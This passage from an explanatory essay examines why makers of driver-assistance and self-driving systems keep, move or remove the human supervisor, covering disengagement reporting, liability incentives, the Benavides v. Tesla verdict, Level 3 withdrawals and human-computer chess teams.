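The reports also leave out most of the driving that matters now. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that they exclude commercial driverless services, tests in other states and features below SAE Level 3. Waymo's fleet drives more miles in a week than the 3.3 million test miles it logged in the 2025 report. Tesla's supervised cars don't appear, so Electrek relies on figures from volunteers. Those gave about 400 miles between critical disengagements for version 13 of Full Self-Driving, and Electrek expected 800 to 1,200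 for version 14. Volunteers decide what counts as critical, and people who record their drives may not be typical owners.

California DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. In April 2026 it adopted rules that focus instead on system failures, cars that get stuck and hard braking. Under the version it proposed in February, braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The hard-braking count depends less on a safety driver's judgement of what to correct, and the count of stuck cars would also cover commercial services. But the hard-braking count does not include cases where a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, so regulators will still need crash reports to find the worst errors.

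## Why makers keep, move or remove the human

When a company decides whether its software still needs a human, it has to consider safety, but also what the human costs, how much customers will pay for unfinished software, and who pays for a crash.

### Who pays the supervisor

A robotaxi company has a strong financial reason to take the human out of the car, but much less reason to get rid of the remote helper. Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour, an invented figure, and the car covers 15 miles in that time. Supervision then costs $2 a mile. If the company moves that person to an office to help 40 cars, which is close to Waymo's ratio, the cost falls to 5 cents a mile. Raising the ratio to 400 cars per helper would save only another 4.5 cents a mile.

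A company that sells cars to the public has the opposite incentive, because its customers pay to use the software, supervise it for free and supply training data as they drive. The software can therefore earn the company money years before it can drive alone.

Selling a system before it can fully drive itself can expose its maker to lawsuits. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a suit by buyers who paid thousands of dollars for Tesla's Full Self-Driving packages. A marketing expert for the buyers said they would not have paid so much if they had known the car could not fully drive itself. Tesla replied that it had clearly described the technology as driver assistance, but the judge did not accept this as a reason to block a class action.

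### How liability can reward the less safe feature

The car maker is responsible for a crash when a Level 3 feature is driving, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, a Polish news report. Courts don't always divide the blame this way, but if they did, a maker could save money by selling the less safe feature, as these invented figures show.

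| Feature | Crashes per 10 million miles | Cost of each crash | Maker's share | Maker's cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 1 | $1 million | All | 10 cents |
| Level 2, driver takes nearly all the blame | 4 | $1 million | 5% | 2 cents |
| Level 2, court gives the maker a third | 4 | $1 million | 33% | 13 cents |

In the second row, the feature crashes four times as often as the Level 3 feature but costs its maker a fifth as much. In the third row, the safer feature is also the cheaper one. A human who takes the blame can therefore be valuable to a company even if he catches few errors.

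### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that when a person with limited control takes the blame, this protects the technology and the company behind it, whether or not anyone intended it. Krikorian saw this "moral crumple zone" in his own crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish points to the missing gauge and to managers who had ignored a recurring fault and cut corners on testing.

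She accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that they got more of the blame than their share of the control justified. To test whether someone is a moral crumple zone, we therefore need to know how much control they had, as well as how much blame they got.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a death between a driver and a car maker. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence in the case as it stood before the trial.

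On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

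| Evidence against the driver | Evidence against Tesla |
|---|---|
| He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet | The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither braked nor sounded an alert |
| He knew that the car would not stop for signs | By the plaintiffs' account, he believed it would stop for a parked car |
| About a minute earlier, a message had told him that the cruise control would not brake | Autopilot worked on this road, although the manual limited its steering to highways and limited-access roads |
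| The plaintiffs' experts accepted that he might have been distracted without Autopilot | In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often restarted Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive |

McGee doesn't fit Elish's idea very well. He only had to look up, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge to look at. At 62 mph, 1,000 feet gave him about 11 seconds to react, four times the average takeover time in experiments. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, so he deserved much of the blame.

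But the strikeouts are strong evidence against Tesla. The company had recorded this driver's failures to supervise the car but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. It could hardly count on his attention as a safeguard. Missy Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the suspension rule in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day.

A Tesla commercial had also claimed that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", which is close to a definition of a moral crumple zone. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial.

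In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the $243 million verdict consisted of $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million covers only Tesla's third of the loss, so the total loss was about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla had often avoided this outcome by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver suing Tesla had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, so Tesla could not blame them for failing to supervise it.

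### The appeal

The best case for Tesla is in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber, a business group, filed with three other associations. The four groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs said the Tesla should have had three more safeguards: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that these were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause more false alarms. They call large verdicts like this an "innovation tax", because a company that adds one safety feature may have to pay for leaving out others.

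The point about false alarms is sound. The argument about industry custom is weaker. Driver-facing cameras and limits to mapped highways were rare in 2019, but General Motors had sold Super Cruise with both since 2017. The NTSB had also recommended better driver monitoring and limits on where driver-assistance features work, after an earlier fatal Tesla crash.

An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disputes that liability hurts innovation, arguing that it encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Liability could do both. A company facing more of it might add a driver camera, or it might withdraw its supervised-driving feature. Withdrawing the feature would probably do little harm to safety, because the evidence that supervised driving prevents crashes is weak.

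A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court won't throw out the verdict, they want it to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled the driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, and Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

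If the verdict stands, it will cost Tesla about $120 for each of the two million American cars in the Autopilot recall. That alone would not make supervised driving unprofitable. But Electrek (2026) reports that dozens of similar cases are pending, and that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in this case. If each of the 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to misuse of Autopilot cost as much as this one, the total would be about $1,550 per car. Most would probably cost far less, especially where the only victim was a driver who had ignored the warnings.

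### Google, Tesla and the Level 3 cars

Google decided to remove the driver after a trial in about 2012, in which employees used a motorway self-driving feature on their commutes. They had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them, but some stopped watching, and the company later said that one had fallen asleep. Google dropped the feature and worked on cars that need no driver, a project that became Waymo. It could afford to spend years on cars that earned nothing. This is the company's own account of a small trial, but it fits the later field studies.

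Tesla chose to sell supervised driving while promising that the supervision would soon end. Two days before McGee's crash, Elon Musk compared drivers to lift operators. He said he would be shocked if human intervention did not make the car less safe by the end of the following year. The comparison is reasonable for very good software, because a driver's harmful corrections can then outnumber the useful ones. But the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla introduced in the Netherlands seven years later still had "Supervised" in its name.

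Mercedes-Benz and BMW tried Level 3, in which the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. By late 2026, both had taken it off their flagship cars and were promoting Level 2 features instead.

| Feature | May the driver look away? | Top speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Yes | 40 mph in the US, 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany | $2,500 a year in the US, plus hardware |
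| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Yes | 60 km/h (37 mph) | €6,000 |
| BMW Motorway Assistant | No, but hands can be off the wheel | 130 km/h (81 mph) | €1,450 in a package for the iX3 |

The BMW prices come from *Mercedes'in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, a Turkish report by DonanımHaber, which expects the 7 Series to get the cheaper package at a similar price. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, explains that American owners could use Drive Pilot only in clear daylight on certain highways in California and Nevada. An owner who spent half an hour a day in suitable traffic on 240 working days a year would pay about $21 in subscription fees for every hour in which they could look away, excluding the cost of the hardware.

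Level 3 is easier to build for low speeds, because during a ten-second warning a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h but about 360 metres at 130 km/h. Level 3 also requires more spending on testing and backup systems, because the maker can't rely on the driver to notice a failure. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that the car maker Stellantis has shelved a Level 3 feature it had declared ready in February 2025. The article cites an analysis that attributes this to high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use.

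Level 3 lost customers because it did too little for the money. None of this shows that on-call drivers fail to take over in time, and the makers may try again. Mercedes expects a more useful system within two or three years. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW cites weak demand but is still developing the technology. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* observes that driver assistance is taking on more tasks and robotaxis are spreading. For now, the market favours cars whose drivers must watch all the time and cars with no driver.

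### What the rules encourage

American rules make it easiest to keep a human driver, at least in name. A car maker can sell a Level 2 feature without a regulator's prior approval, and NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls afterwards. California requires permits for automated vehicles only from Level 3 up, so a company that leaves the driver responsible can avoid the permits as well as much of the liability. But California also lets companies remove the driver once they have a permit, and the Benavides verdict means that keeping a responsible driver protects a company from liability less reliably.

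In Europe, regulators approve features before they go on sale. DonanımHaber reports that BMW's new system is certified under the rules for driver control assistance systems, which could let BMW offer it in 60 countries. Interia reports that in 2026 the Netherlands became the first European country to allow Tesla's supervised system, with the driver still responsible for crashes. These approvals favour Level 2, but United Nations regulations, which many European countries apply, have allowed Level 3 at up to 130 km/h on motorways since 2023. The law alone therefore doesn't explain why BMW's Level 3 system was limited to 60 km/h.

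China has tightened the rules for supervised driving while starting to allow Level 3. In 2025, the government told car makers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance features could do. That December, it approved the first two Level 3 models for use on a limited set of roads in Beijing and Chongqing. So the rules in all three places leave companies a choice, and cost and demand explain more of their decisions than the rules do.

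### What happened to chess teams

People who expect humans and software to keep working together often cite chess. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to people, programs and teams of both, called centaurs. In a centaur, the program could suggest moves, but the human made the final decision. Centaurs consistently came first, although chess programs could already beat the best humans.

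Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used software to study how a weaker chess player can help a stronger one. In place of a human they used Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players, at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, a network trained by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and when they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

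| Player or team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a chess engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained to pick the better partner | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 0.80 |

The oracle could play out both suggestions against the actual opponent before choosing one. No real manager can do that, but the oracle's score shows how much the partners could have gained from better choices.

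The engine at the top of the 0.48 to 0.50 range was far stronger than either partner and would have scored 0.94 playing alone. But it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when its weaker partners would be playing. The trained network did better because it had learned when each partner was likely to succeed.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger versions of Leela. With the first of these, the team still beat Leela alone. With the two strongest, neither the engine nor the trained network could make the team better than Leela alone. The oracle still could, by using Maia's move in a small number of important positions. So a much weaker partner may still be able to improve the team, but it becomes very hard to tell when to use its move.

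A supervising driver faces the same problem. He may have information that the software lacks, but he has to recognise the few moments when that information matters and avoid intervening the rest of the time. With remote assistance, the car's software determines when to request human help.

The experiment can't show when real people stopped helping in chess, because no people took part. Maia also chose its moves without looking ahead, whereas human players can look ahead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, says that from around 2007 centaurs increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. Humans now mainly prepare openings before the game. He gives no tournament figures, and the freestyle series ended in 2008, so there is no clear record of the decline.

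Correspondence chess, in which players may consult engines for days, offers some indirect evidence about how much the human adds. Almost every top-level game is now a draw, so the human's choices rarely decide the result. But draws would also become common if both human-engine teams played close to perfectly, so the draws alone don't show that the human adds little.

### How an open road differs from a chessboard

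Humans should stay useful for longer in driving than in chess. A chess program is given the position of every piece and all the legal moves, and it can play millions of practice games against itself, each with a clear result. A self-driving car may encounter a road layout that nobody has programmed or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Its simulations can be wrong about what other people will do, and its worst errors are too rare to count easily.

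Time pressure makes the human's help less useful. A centaur player, who played chess with a computer's help, could compare several moves before choosing one, while a supervising driver may have two seconds to respond to a surprise. He also can't see what the software plans to do unless the car shows him. Supervised driving could therefore stop being useful while the human still knows things that the software doesn't. A remote helper who advises a stationary car works in conditions closer to the chess player's.

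### How long the pairing lasts

Branwen expects the human to become a liability quickly. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes his view that centaurs had an advantage in chess for barely a decade and in Go for a year at best. The post's title goes further, claiming that no useful pairing will last more than ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects the paired phase to be short.

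Branwen's best argument is about speed. If a fraction h of the time a task takes is human work, and software makes the rest s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If the human's part of a task takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. So the faster the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the human, perhaps even if the software is worse in other ways.

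This applies well to code review and to the Waymos that waited for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout. It hardly applies to supervised driving, because the driver watches the software without slowing it down. Branwen also suggests that pilots may no longer make flying safer, since human error now causes most airline accidents. That doesn't follow, because accident records leave out the failures that pilots corrected.

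A commenter on avturchin's post objected that board games are a poor guide to other work because they have full information and limited options. Branwen replied that the economist Tyler Cowen and the former world champion Garry Kasparov had generalised from chess when centaurs, or human-computer teams, were winning. That is a fair answer to people who used chess as evidence that pairing would last, but it doesn't make chess a good model of driving.

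Tesla's Autopilot began steering cars in 2015, so supervised driving has been sold for more than ten years. It is less clear whether the pairing has been useful, because the crash studies show little benefit. A pairing can last because it makes money, even if the human and the software are no safer together.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, think the design of the tool matters more. They distinguish tools that replace a person's expertise from tools that need it. An automatic gearbox works without help, while a stethoscope is no use to someone who can't interpret the sounds. If a tool is meant to automate a whole task but fails, they argue, it is also a poor collaborator, because it leaves the expert idle until something goes wrong.

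Their main example comes from flying. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flyable, but the startled crew had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced many warnings at once. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. A head-up display, by contrast, projects flight information in front of the pilot, who keeps flying. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing. They give no figures, and pilots may use automatic landing in worse weather, so the comparison could be unfair.

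Car safety records support Autor and Manyika's argument better, since automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver in charge, has a much stronger record than supervised driving. But they go too far when they say that imperfect automation is not a first step towards perfect automation. Waymo started with imperfect cars and paid trained people to supervise them until the software could drive alone. Autor and Manyika's warning applies better to products that make an untrained customer the last safeguard.

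They also accept that collaboration isn't always best. Nobody wants to help an automatic gearbox change gear, for example, and they think AI may eventually take over driving. On that view, a well-designed pairing of human and machine is worth having until full automation is possible, which they expect to take most of the next decade in many kinds of work.

### Whether the human disappears or changes jobs

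In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's Autopilot until 2022, explained why removing the driver takes so long. He recalled an almost perfect ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014, but argued that a good demonstration is only the start. Going from 90 per cent reliability to 99 per cent takes a lot of work, he said, and going from 99 to 99.9 takes about as much again. If he is right, software can spend many years usually working but still needing someone to correct it.

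He also thinks an empty driver's seat can be misleading, because robotaxi companies have moved people out of passengers' sight. This is true of the remote helpers and the field staff who retrieve stranded cars. But none of them does the driver's old job of watching for an error that could cause a crash within seconds, which Waymo's software has taken over.

The new jobs are also far fewer than the driving jobs they replace. If Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars to 300,000 and each car needed a tenth as much help, the number of helpers on duty would rise from about 70 to about 700. But each helper would support more than 400 cars, and most people who used to drive for a living would have to find other work.

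The remote role could last a long time, because it costs a few cents a mile and a company would save little by eliminating it. People outside the company also want someone to talk to when a car gets stuck, as San Francisco's dispatchers did during the blackout.
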